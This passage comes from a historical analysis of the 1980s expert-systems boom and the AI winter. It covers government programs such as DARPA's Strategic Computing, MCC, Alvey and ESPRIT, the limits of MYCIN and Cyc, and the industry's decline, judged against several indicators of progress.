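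Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed in the early 1980s out of concern about nuclear war, attacked the program for a different reason. It feared that a scouting vehicle would become a robot tank and that unreliable software would make life-and-death decisions. The group took the possibility that military AI would work seriously enough to campaign against it, although one of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, complained that the field was full of false promises.

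### What DARPA got for its money

DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle was an eight-wheeled robot, 12 feet tall, which its builders tested in the hills outside Denver. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro recalls joining at the last minute to improve his team's proposal. It was 300 pages long and covered the problem, the company's capabilities and its management plan, but didn't mention a technical approach.

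The robot learned to follow roads, but cross-country driving was much harder. In 1987 a team from Hughes Research Laboratories got it to travel about 600 meters over rough ground at roughly 3 kilometers an hour, finding its own way around rocks and ravines. This was a real result for robotics, but four years into a ten-year program, the robot was still far too slow for military scouting. At 3 kilometers an hour, the planned 50-kilometer mission would take nearly 17 hours, compared with 50 minutes at the target speed.

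DARPA gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987, partly because its results were disappointing and partly because the program had lost funding and the leaders who had protected it. Cooper left DARPA in July 1985 and Kahn in September. At the end of that year, Congress passed a deficit-reduction law that halted the growth of the defense budget and disrupted Strategic Computing. Jack Schwartz took over the computing office in November 1987.

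The other two applications also fell short of the plan. The pilot's associate reached the demonstration stage but never went into service. The Navy received planning programs for its Pacific Fleet, but these were closer to ordinary expert systems than to the battle manager DARPA had described. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the promised machine intelligence, though they credit it with some remarkable technical successes.

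DARPA then shifted to high-performance computing, which used very fast machines for scientific "grand challenges". Roland and Shiman, quoted by Haigh, write that "numerical processing replaced logical processing as the defining goal." DARPA therefore kept spending on computers after it stopped treating AI as the purpose. This fits the early assumption that parallel hardware was ready for rapid progress, but counts against the same assumption about AI software.

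### The case for the defense

Many veterans of Strategic Computing believe it made a historic contribution, and parts of their case are strong, including its effect on the research workforce. DARPA planned to create 15 to 20 new research groups of about 100 professionals each, or 1,500 to 2,000 people in all, while ICOT had about 100 engineers. Even if DARPA achieved only a fraction of this, it trained many researchers, and their skills remained useful when the program's goals changed.

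The vehicle outside Denver is too narrow a basis for judging DARPA's whole program. Haigh reports that speech recognition progressed well. DARPA's support for the Navlab at Carnegie-Mellon, which worked on self-driving vehicles, laid an important foundation for later work. The program also supported parallel computers, including those of the start-up Thinking Machines.

But these successes are weak evidence that expert systems had started a new regime. The speech systems that improved most in the late 1980s relied on probabilities estimated from recordings rather than rules taken from specialists. Parallel computers were used mainly for scientific calculation. Kahn's argument that research leads to results nobody can specify in advance therefore held up fairly well. It is a good reason to fund research broadly, but little reason to expect steady progress from any one method.

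### MCC, the companies' own response

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was probably a private consortium, though histories often list it among the government programs. Toosi and colleagues write that the US government established it. In Roland and Shiman's more detailed account, William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, gathered 18 industry leaders in Orlando in early 1982, and they formed the consortium. Many of the founding members were wary of government money because of the rules attached. The government's main contribution was a 1984 law that limited the damages companies faced if a court found that their joint research broke antitrust law.

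Joining MCC cost companies $150,000 at first and later $1 million. Members then chose which research to finance. MCC kept the patents and, for three years, licensed them only to the companies that had paid for the work. It had 19 members when it opened in September 1983. Its programs covered computer-aided design and manufacturing, computer architecture, software, and chip packaging. AI was part of the architecture program, which included Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could use.

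The reported budgets for MCC are hard to reconcile. Roland and Shiman say that its members invested $300 million over eight years, an average of $37.5 million a year, but also that its annual budget was approaching $70 million by 1985. Haigh writes that Cyc alone received more than $500 million. That is more than Roland and Shiman's total for all of MCC, and close to the $560 million the consortium would have spent in eight years at $70 million a year. The $500 million is therefore more plausible as a high estimate for the whole consortium than as Cyc's share.

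MCC did not produce an American rival to the Fifth Generation. Some members left and others joined, and in 1994, as MCC was collapsing, Cyc moved to a private company. MCC's members chose to spend their own money on it, which is some evidence that executives took Japanese competition seriously. It is weaker evidence that they had confidence in AI, since they could pay for chip packaging or design tools and leave AI to others.

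### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain began the Alvey program in 1983. Garvey puts its budget at $500 million, from government and industry. According to Phillips, it covered knowledge-based systems, chips with very dense circuits, software engineering and speech technology. The program brought AI back into favor in Britain ten years after the Lighthill report. British researchers were less likely than Americans to turn their results into start-ups, which Phillips attributes to a business climate less friendly to new companies.

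The European Community's program, ESPRIT, was larger, at $1.5 billion over five years. It covered microelectronics, software, office systems, factory automation and advanced information processing. Most of the AI work was in the last of these. ICL of Britain, Bull of France and Siemens of Germany also responded directly to Japan by setting up a joint research center in Munich.

Garvey writes that the size of Strategic Computing inspired ESPRIT, and he describes an arms race among national programs. The timing makes the link to ESPRIT doubtful. DARPA first presented Strategic Computing to Congress in April 1983 and finished its plan at the end of October, and the article Garvey cites for ESPRIT's budget appeared in November, so ESPRIT's organizers would have had very little time to react. Both programs could have been responding to Japan, and Europe also had long-standing worries about its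 own computer industry.

| Program | Start | Budget | Who paid | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982 | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) over 11 years | Japanese government | The central purpose, along with parallel hardware |
| Strategic Computing | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | US government | One layer of research, plus three applications |
| MCC | 1983 | $300 million over eight years | Member companies | Part of the architecture program |
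| Alvey | 1983 | $500 million | British government and industry | Knowledge-based systems and speech |
| ESPRIT | 1984 | $1.5 billion over five years | European Community and industry | Mostly in one of five areas |

The three public programs outside Japan had combined budgets of about $3 billion, roughly seven times what Japan spent on its Fifth Generation project. This comparison overstates the response in AI, because most of the money was for chips, software and computers of every kind. No reliable total exists for AI alone. If, for example, a quarter of the $3 billion went to AI, that would be $750 million, still nearly twice the cost of the Japanese project.

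### Were states responding to progress?

Western governments were responding to measured Japanese progress, but mostly in industries other than AI. Japan had already overtaken American manufacturers in memory chips and was taking market share in cars and consumer electronics, but it had no comparable record in AI. When Western governments planned their programs in 1982 and 1983, ICOT's project was still in the first of its three stages, and its large parallel machines were years away. Governments were therefore reacting to a plan, and they assumed that a country so good at making chips would also be good at carrying it out.

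Some of the funding did rest on results in AI. XCON had been in daily use since 1980, and DARPA's planners could point to working expert systems with about 2,000 rules. Kahn seems to have sincerely believed the field was ready. But success at a narrow task like configuring computers was weak evidence that AI could control battlefield vehicles, and two of the Pentagon's own advisers said AI was not ready. Kahn also changed the rival in his drafts from Japan to the Soviet Union, which suggests that DARPA wanted the program anyway and used foreign competition mainly to justify it.

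The third indicator is whether governments renewed the work after review. DARPA kept funding computing but dropped its flagship AI project about five years before the Fifth Generation ended, so Japan's failure cannot explain the cut. Europe continued ESPRIT into the 1990s as a general information technology program. According to Akarinohon, MITI stopped funding large computer research projects of this kind after 1992, though it did support work on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules.

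By this indicator, the boom was not a regime shift, despite the size of the budgets. Governments began their programs before anyone could test the central assumptions. When results came in, the governments of Japan and the United States, which had led these efforts, moved their money to other kinds of computing.

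## Did expert systems get better or broader as more was put into them?

DARPA's plan for a naval battle manager with 20,000 rules made sense only if expert systems improved as they grew. Builders could invest more in a system by writing more rules, hiring more knowledge engineers or buying a faster computer. If the boom was a regime shift, at least one of these investments would have made systems better by an amount people could estimate in advance, or made them useful in more fields.

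XCON is the best evidence that adding rules helped, since its reported error rate fell from about a quarter to a few percent as its rule base grew. But DEC was disappointed in the first year, which showed that the company could not predict what a given set of rules would achieve. Many of the later rules also covered new products or new duties, so it is impossible to say how many rules it took to halve the errors.

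### What it cost to add knowledge

At SACON's rate of four hours per rule, ten knowledge engineers could write about 5,000 rules a year if specialists gave them ten times as much time as one engineer would need. Better tools could shorten the programming, but specialists still needed time to explain their reasoning in interviews.

Consulting more specialists also brought in disagreements. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999), a review of ways to keep rule bases up to date, gives a simple example. Dr. Thick believes a company's profits rise when foreign sales rise, and Dr. Thin believes they fall. A program that contains both rules can conclude that profits have both risen and fallen.

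One program in the review, HT4, handles this by sorting its chains of inference into groups that contain no contradictions. In the example, foreign sales are up, domestic sales are down, and the program has to explain higher investor confidence, more wage restraint and lower inflation. The group that assumes higher profits explains all three observations, while the group that assumes lower profits explains only two, so the evidence favors higher profits. This works only if somebody has recorded the outcomes. Otherwise the knowledge engineer has to bring the specialists back and settle the dispute in person.

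Specialists can also be wrong without anyone contradicting them. Researchers used HT4 and a related program, QMOD, to find errors in published theories about how nerves and glands interact. They found the errors using the same data that the theories' supporters had published as evidence.

The work also continued after a program covered its field. Menzies cites a 1989 report by Compton and colleagues that one expert system always needed another important change, and uses it to argue that a rule base may never stop changing, even when its subject does. DEC's new products could explain most of the changes to XCON, but they cannot explain continued changes to a program about a stable subject.

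Upkeep limits how large an expert system can grow. If half of all rules change every year, as at XCON, and each change takes the same four hours as a new rule, one person can keep 1,000 rules up to date but has no time to add any. A company that wanted 10,000 rules would permanently need ten people for upkeep alone. Many real changes were surely quicker than that, but the work still grows with the number of rules.

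### Rules that affect each other

Two rules can interfere if both match the same situation, so that the engine must choose between them, or if one changes data that the other tests. A system with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a tenfold increase from 500 to 5,000 rules increases the number of pairs about a hundredfold, from about 125,000 to about 12.5 million.

Most of these pairs never matter in practice, because builders can divide the rules into modules. If 5,000 rules form 50 modules of 100 rules each, 247,500 pairs lie within the same module, about 2 percent of the total. XCON's subtask markers had a similar effect. But some rules still interacted across subtasks, because the cabling rules had to work with the layout the cabinet rules produced.

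Modules also help only if maintainers can tell what each rule is for. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) argue in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that large rule bases seldom made this clear. In their system, CLASP, a rule names only the operation to perform, and separate "methods" specify how to perform it. For example, a rule might call for displaying a car's status whenever the driver's door opens. One method warns about low tire pressure and another about low brake fluid. To add a warning about the battery, a programmer writes one more method without changing the rule. Yen and colleagues explain the benefits with small examples like this one, so their paper does not show how much work the design would save in a system with thousands of rules.

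The total cost of knowledge probably rose roughly in proportion to the amount added where builders kept modules separate, and faster where they did not. This is an inference from how the programs worked, because none of these figures shows how the cost per rule changed as a single commercial system grew.

### Were a few hundred rules enough?

Feigenbaum responded that an expert system did not need to be large. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum still insists that a few hundred good rules are enough.

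In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, reports that when doctors used MYCIN as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. McCarthy was criticizing expert systems in this lecture, so he had no motive to overstate MYCIN's performance.

But if Feigenbaum was right, the returns on further investment fell sharply once a program had its few hundred rules. Its knowledge came from specialists, who had little more to teach it once it matched them. More rules could help it cover more cases, but nobody had a method for making it much better than the specialists. Such a program could still be very useful to a company, but it gave forecasters less reason to expect steady improvement.

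### Failure outside the rules

MYCIN's high scores also came from cases its builders had meant it to handle. McCarthy calls expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually give no sign that a case lies outside it.

His example is a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over. Cholera kills through fluid loss, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics. They had no way to represent death, so the program could not infer that the patient might die before finishing the treatment.

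A knowledge engineer could have fixed this failure in an afternoon by adding a rule for cholera, but it was harder to think of cholera before a patient had it. Some gaps were also easier for users to notice than others. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the Stanford group had finished MYCIN, so a user who entered the new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". That reply was unhelpful but safe, whereas the cholera advice looked like any other recommendation.

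McCarthy grants that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhea, and that MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits. But a program that needs such a user cannot replace the expert, and hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. Some specialists told McCarthy that it would be fit to sell if somebody kept its medical knowledge current. Others thought it was far from usable because it gave no warning of its limits.

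Expert systems outside medicine had the same problem. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, wrote in *AI: great expectations* (1988) that expert systems were extremely brittle outside a narrow range and that broadening them had been "frustratingly difficult". He also thought they were mildly successful in industry and here to stay.

### The thousandth case

Unlike most doctors, MYCIN would not have learned from the infections it treated, and would have used the same rules for its thousandth patient as for its first. McCarthy points out that this would have been difficult to change, because the program never compared one patient's infection with another's. It asked many questions about the current patient, but it had no general concept of a patient that would have let it look for patterns across cases. When an expert system did improve with use, as XCON did, it was because people had studied its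 mistakes and rewritten the rules.

Some programs used machine learning to find rules in data, which reduced the need to interview experts. Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program from 1976, searched for rules linking chemical structures to their measured spectra and found some useful ones for a small family of steroids. In 1982, RX searched patient records for drug side effects and interactions. Both programs needed good machine-readable data and a builder who had already decided what kinds of rule to look for.

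The wider field turned to this remedy late in the boom. According to Senator, knowledge acquisition first appeared as a category at AI's main American conference in 1986, with four papers, and the 1987 conference grouped it with machine learning. Statistical learning began to leave the laboratory only during the AI winter that followed, too late to do much for the companies selling shells in 1985.

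Douglas Lenat, who later advised Inference, a company that sold expert-system shells, tried to build programs that made their own discoveries. His 1976 program AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. It arrived at prime numbers and other familiar ideas, though Lenat had to recognize and name them, before it ran out of interesting things to try.

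Lenat drew a rough law from this. Each discovery had used about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to about 24 discoveries, so the number of discoveries was about equal to the number of heuristics. AM could not write new heuristics itself. This is one of the few quantitative claims from the period about the effect of adding knowledge, and it implies that discoveries would increase only in proportion to the heuristics people added. The claim is hard to check, because Lenat did not publish the program's code and critics complained in 1984 that his descriptions of it were incomplete.

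His next program, EURISKO, could invent heuristics. In 1981 it helped him win a national tournament in a game about designing spaceship fleets, and he credited 60 percent of the win to himself and 40 percent to the program. But EURISKO's heuristics for inventing heuristics stopped being productive too.

### What carried over to new fields

EMYCIN had shown that the inference engine could be reused in new fields but the rules could not. Knowledge engineers could also reuse their methods, so a team that had finished a medical program knew how to start an engineering one.

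Combining rules from different expert systems would have been difficult even within one field, because builders chose each system's terms for a single purpose. A hospital that wanted to compare patients could not simply have added MYCIN's rules to its program, because those rules could not refer to more than one patient.

EURISKO is an exception. While working on circuit design, it found that symmetrical chips tended to be good ones. When Lenat later used it to design fleets, it made them symmetrical too, justifying this by the earlier result on chips. The idea did transfer between distant fields, but symmetry is very general and would not have helped a company move from diagnosing infections to approving credit.

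Expert systems were also narrow compared with the jobs of the people they copied. Senator notes that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's work, so even an excellent diagnostic program did little for a doctor's overall productivity. A program for the next part of the job required another round of interviews. The boom only partly meets the sixth indicator, one method that carries over to many tasks, because the method was easy to apply to new fields but knowledge gathered for one field did not reduce the work needed for the next.

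### Cyc

EURISKO eventually stopped finding new ideas. Lenat concluded that people keep finding them because they can draw analogies from a vast store of common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc at MCC, a research consortium of computer companies, to write that store down by hand. Once it was large enough, Cyc was supposed to learn by reading and eventually by running experiments. Lenat also expected common sense to cure brittleness and give specialized programs a shared body of knowledge.

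The first published plan for Cyc, from 1985, was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988, one of each kind, and about 30,000 by 1993, mostly by copying and editing earlier entries. A typical article was one paragraph long and took about a day to encode, so the team estimated 150 person-years of work, which a staff of 20 could manage. The team expected each article to need dozens of new concepts at first, but after a few thousand articles, only one new concept for every ten. If the effort per article had fallen as sharply as this forecast implied, Cyc would have been strong evidence for a new regime.

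The Cyc team had been encoding what encyclopedias say, but soon found that the system needed what they leave out because every reader already knows it. To understand two short test sentences, which said that Napoleon had died and that Wellington was saddened, Cyc needed facts about death, time, war and the mixed feelings people can have about an enemy. Missing facts led to strange conclusions. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting, because the team had encoded that bronze remains bronze when it melts but not that a statue must keep its shape.

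Lenat's forecasts moved back as the work went on:

| Date | Assertions in Cyc | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | Practical use from 1993 |
| 1989–91 | About 1 million | Learning mainly by reading from about 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million, after a major rewrite | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007 |
| 2022 | About 30 million | |

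An assertion is any fact or rule in the knowledge base. In 1995 Lenat estimated that the first million assertions had taken about 100 person-years, or 12 minutes each at 2,000 hours a year. The later total of 2,000 person-years for 30 million assertions works out at eight minutes each. Lenat estimated that a full rule took about 80 minutes, including interviews and testing, so most of the assertions must have been simpler facts. The work per assertion did not increase as Cyc grew, and may have decreased a little. But it never fell in the way the 1985 plan had forecast, and Cyc did not begin to learn on its own at any size.

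Cyc's reasoning also became more specialized. A general inference engine was too slow with so many assertions to choose from, so the team wrote special ones for particular kinds of question. Cyc had two in 1986, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. When a question took too long, the staff often asked a human expert how to answer it quickly and then wrote the shortcut into the program. This was another case of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. By 2010 the team had switched off the most general engine because Cyc ran faster without it.

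Contradictions were another obstacle. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. Cyc instead divided its assertions into contexts, so that it could store two religions' incompatible claims about Jesus, for example, without an error. By 2010, however, Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and even a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

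Haigh's figure of 400 researchers for Cyc, like the doubtful $500 million, looks far too high. Over ten years, 400 people would have put in 4,000 person-years. That is 40 times the 100 person-years Lenat reported in 1995 and twice the 2,000 for the project's first four decades, which cost about $200 million according to Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*. Both of Haigh's figures fit the whole consortium much better.

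Liu judges Cyc a failure, with no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years. Liu credits Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc, with unusual financial stability, but finds that the known commercial uses relied on fairly standard methods. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one of those uses, a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Cyc's general knowledge saved little work there, since the builders still had to add new medical information and a new interface, much as they would have for an ordinary expert system.

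Others judge Cyc more kindly. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that its techniques for representing context and reasoning on a large scale have affected most people's lives. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Senator (2026) considers it perhaps the period's most significant attempt to write knowledge down formally.

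Some researchers still pursue the goal. *A community driven vision for a new knowledge resource for AI* (2025) reports on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed what kind of knowledge resource AI now needs. They proposed an open framework in which many contributors would build modules for practical applications.

The boom fails on the fifth indicator, which is whether performance rose predictably with added input. Lenat made unusually specific predictions about Cyc and had decades to test them. The number of assertions in Cyc grew about thirtyfold after 1990 without producing the change he expected. Cyc may well have influenced later software, but that influence doesn't count toward this indicator.

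### Computing power

Expert systems may simply have been short of computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argues that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. In *Figure from ROBOT* (1998), a page from his book, he estimates that an individual AI program had about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second) throughout 1960 to 1990, which includes the boom. Computers became much more efficient, but laboratories used the gain to buy cheaper machines for more people.

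The economist Robin Hanson questioned this argument in an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998). He asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anybody. If it depended on the typical computer, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. His question bears on the seventh indicator, which concerns the leading systems of each year. Moravec's flat line describes ordinary programs, but some leading programs, such as those that ran on Lisp machines, had more computing power.

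Even so, a much faster machine would barely have improved XCON's answers. The program rarely searched through alternatives, so the same order and rules would have produced the same diagram sooner. When DEC rewrote the engine and cut processing time about tenfold, the gain was shorter waits. Faster machines did help chess programs, because a program that looks more moves ahead usually plays better. Moravec names computer chess as the main exception to his flat line.

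Computer speed mattered more for some other systems. DARPA's vehicle had to apply its rules while moving, and Cyc's general engine might have been usable on a fast enough computer. But a faster computer could not have supplied the missing fact about melted statues.

Training compute is the amount of calculation a program performs while it learns from examples. MYCIN and XCON did not learn this way, so they used none, and Epoch AI's historical data on training compute do not help show whether expert systems got better or broader as more was put into them.

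The boom does not meet the seventh indicator, because the improvements in the leading expert systems did not come from computing power. Moravec's evidence for a link between power and performance comes mostly from later years. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an earlier draft, puts personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993 and more than 100 in 1997, and connects the increase to programs that could read text, recognize speech and steer cars across the country. By then, speech recognition, at least, had moved to probabilities estimated from recordings, so builders could use extra computing power to reduce errors without interviewing experts.

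## How quickly did the boom unwind, and what survived?

Some researchers expected trouble while investment was still growing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel on the danger of a collapse, held at the 1984 annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott opened the panel by describing a worst case for the next five years, the "AI winter", though he thought even a milder version was unlikely.

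### How much of the worst case came true?

McDermott's five years ended in 1989. The table also shows how things stood in 1993, the usual date for the end of the winter.

| McDermott's worst case | By 1989 | By 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles fail and Strategic Computing collapses | Mostly true. DARPA had dropped its vehicle, which could drive but was far too slow | Mostly true. DARPA had moved on to high-performance computing |
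| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government gets out of computing | False. The project was still running | Half true. The machines worked but had almost no economic effect, while the government went on funding computer research, including work on neural networks |
| Every start-up fails | Mostly false. LMI and Palladian had failed | Mostly false. Symbolics was bankrupt, but Inference, IntelliCorp, Carnegie Group and Gensym were in business |
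| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other large companies lose interest | Mostly false. DuPont and IBM had been adding expert systems | Partly true. Texas Instruments had stopped making Lisp machines, and other large companies had cut back |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | False, though a backlash had begun | Mostly false. Funding was scarcer and favored specific applications |
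| Researchers rename their projects | Partly true | Largely true |

In 1989, Japan's project had about three years left and three of the four main shell companies were still independent. Haigh therefore overstates the collapse when writing in Communications of the ACM that, by the end of the decade, the disaster was happening just as McDermott had described it. Even in 1993, the parts of McDermott's scenario that used "every" or "all" were wrong.

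The renaming started before the bust. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from one of America's 50 largest companies said the company's four-person AI group was replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI". Senator lists other substitutes that researchers used in funding proposals, such as "machine intelligence" and "decision support". By 1993, AAAI was marketing its applications conference to some businesses as "Intelligent Systems at Work", according to council minutes in AAAI (1993).

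Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the panel, correctly expected a shakeout among AI-machine makers and expert-system companies. He also expected government funding to hold steady or grow, but DARPA abandoned its vehicle three years later.

Roger Schank of Yale worried most about large corporations, many of which were filling their AI groups with people who had little training in the field. He thought that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department and research would lose its funding. DARPA's cuts do not fit this account well, because they followed a deficit-reduction law and the departure of the program's leaders, while many corporations were still building up their AI groups.

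John McDermott, who had created XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would leave. He argued that someone who expected a perfect program and got a useful one would simply become better informed about the technology. The shell companies' early customers did learn more about it, but many of them then stopped buying.

### What fell first

Lisp machine makers declined first. Symbolics's product sales peaked in fiscal 1986, and LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. DARPA dropped its autonomous land vehicle project at the end of that year. Companies that sold expert-system shells held out slightly longer. Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988, and IntelliCorp had its last profitable year in 1989. Conference business and press coverage shrank from the late 1980s into the 1990s.

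Corporate use of expert systems held up longer than the businesses that supplied them. Expert Systems Strategies (2020), a trade newsletter from about 1990 that the Computer History Museum later put online, reported that user companies had grown steadily more confident over three years. They had built a few systems and found that the technology worked, although most corporate computing departments were still skeptical.

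The published record is consistent with the newsletter's account, although a newsletter about expert systems had reason to be optimistic. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and 97 percent of the papers had appeared since 1986. Publication delay explains some of those late dates, since a system that went into service in 1985 might not appear in print until 1987. Companies also seldom publish a paper when they stop using a system, so some of the 440 were probably out of use by 1993.

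A survey of British organizations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that they made very little use of the available technology and often applied it to routine jobs. The 12 senior managers interviewed generally agreed that British firms risked losing ground to foreign competitors as a result.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, writes that a market predicted to reach $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller, or roughly $400 million. The prediction was probably a 1985 projection, reproduced by Gaines (2000) in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, that the AI market would grow from $719 million in 1985 to $4.2 billion in 1990. If so, Phillips's $400 million figure for the AI industry more likely refers to 1990 than to 1986.

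### Conferences, newspapers and books

In 1985 the main international AI conference drew more than 7,500 people to Los Angeles. Gaines recalls the atmosphere of a rock concert, with thousands trying to get into theaters that held 500 or fewer. The next year he and a colleague planned a workshop on knowledge acquisition for about 40 specialists and received over 400 requests to attend.

Attendance at AAAI's 1988 conference looks lower than in 1985, at 5,588 paid admissions (Clancey and Mazzetti 1988, *AAAI News*). Another 1,731 exhibitor staff and 185 journalists brought the total to 7,504. If the 1985 figure also included these groups, interest had not fallen by the summer after the Lisp machine market collapsed. Gaines writes that by 2000 attendance at both conferences had dwindled and the exhibits had virtually disappeared.

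AAAI's accounts show that companies left faster than researchers. Between 1987 and 1992, its profit fell by 97 percent on exhibits and 85 percent on tutorials, but by only 4 percent on memberships. Profits exaggerate the drop in sales because a conference hall costs about the same with fewer stands. Exhibitors still paid AAAI $273,000 in 1992, nearly all of which went on costs. The 4 percent fall also understates the loss of members, because AAAI had raised its regular annual fee from $25 to $40. In March 1993, its treasurer reported that exhibit revenue had "plummeted" further and that membership had been falling for two years.

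Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured press attention to AI. They collected every paragraph in the New York Times since January 1986 that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid people to judge whether it was about AI and how optimistic it was. The share of articles that discussed AI fell from about 1987, when the AI winter began, to a low in 1995. Over the 30 years of the study, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, so coverage seems to have declined more than it became pessimistic.

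The decline showed up later in books. Haigh uses Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of English texts. Use of "artificial intelligence" was already rising in the 1970s and rose sharply in the 1980s. "Expert systems" was just as common at its peak late in the decade. Both phrases fell steeply during the 1990s, but "expert systems" fell faster. Gaines found a similar pattern in a university library's catalogue, where the number of books with "expert systems" in the title grew fastest between 1986 and 1992. Most of those books therefore appeared when the suppliers were already in trouble, probably because books take years to write and publish.

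Senator's counts from AAAI's applications conference, which accepted only programs already in service, are harder to read:

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

Assuming no title used both words, their combined share rose from 40 percent in 1989 to 69 percent in 1993, then dropped to 31 percent the next year. With so few papers, two or three titles can change these percentages substantially. The total number of papers fell by almost half in the first four years. Phil Klahr, who chaired the 1993 program, thought that academic submission rules did not suit this conference, and he had much more success when committee members asked for papers directly. The decline in papers therefore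 partly reflects how little companies gained by writing up their software.

The next table brings these series together with Symbolics's sales. The AAAI figures start in 1987 and may have peaked earlier.

| Measure | Peak or earliest figure | Later figure | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics's product sales | $101.6 million, fiscal 1986 | $55.6 million, fiscal 1988 | Just over 2 years at that rate |
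| AAAI's profit from exhibits | $380,086, 1987 | $11,093, 1992 | Under 5 years |
| AAAI's profit from tutorials | $594,434, 1987 | $87,283, 1992 | Under 5 years |
| Papers at the applications conference | 30, 1989 | 16, 1993 | Slightly more than 4 years at that rate |
| AI's share of New York Times articles | About 1987 | Low point, 1995 | Unknown |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | Late 1980s | Under a third of the peak, 2010 | Some time before 2010 |

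Sales and trade-show income thus halved within a few years, while the vocabulary took much longer to fade.

The fourth indicator is whether the number of people involved in AI and the attention given to it grew faster in the 1980s than before. Attention, measured by book mentions, clearly did, but the number of people, measured by membership, probably did not. SIGART, the older AI group, had 3,500 members in 1978 and had been growing about 23 percent a year. At that rate it would have reached about 22,500 by 1987. AAAI's membership revenue in 1992 was $446,031, which equals about 11,000 people at the regular fee. The comparison is rough because these are two different organizations, and AAAI charged students half price and foreign members extra. But to have matched the earlier pace, AAAI would have needed about 22,500 members in 1987 and then lost about half of them by 1992.

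Nearly all of this evidence is American or in English. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. South Korea may have been catching up from a low base, but its growth suggests that local causes, such as American defense budgets, contributed substantially to the winter, along with the limits of the technology.

### What happened to the early systems

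Gill used a catalogue compiled in 1987 to trace an important subset of the first wave of commercial expert systems by telephone, and collected detailed information on each one. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, but about a third continued to thrive.

If the systems disappeared at a steady rate, about 20 percent went each year and half were gone in just over three years. A company with 200 systems would then have needed to build 40 a year to keep the number constant. New systems could therefore have kept total use from falling around 1990, even though most of the early programs were disappearing.

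Gill's sample may overstate survival, because a telephone survey can most easily trace systems whose owners still exist and whose staff remember them. But companies replace ordinary software too, and without a comparison group his figures do not show that expert systems fell out of use unusually early.

His most surprising finding concerns the causes. The short-lived systems had generally not failed to meet their technical or economic goals. More important were managerial problems:

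- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep the people who had built it;
- the project stalled when it passed from developers to a maintenance team;
- the organization's priorities changed.

Northwest's SeatAdvisor, which the airline stopped after a merger, is a good example of the last of these, although it never reached regular use.

The two middle causes, though managerial, were partly due to the technology. A company can usually give a departing programmer's code to another programmer, but when an expert system's developer left, the company also lost that person's understanding of how the rules depended on one another and of the interviews behind them. DEC could replace such people because it trained maintainers for about a year, which would not have been worthwhile for a program that saved $100,000 a year. Better management could have kept more systems alive, but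 it was unusually expensive because the rules were hard for newcomers to change.

Gill's study is mixed evidence on the first indicator, paying use in ordinary operations. A third of the systems were still valuable to their owners after at least five years, many more than we would expect if the boom had been pure hype. But most of the programs that the boom's supporters could cite in 1987 were out of use by 1992.

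### Where the rules went

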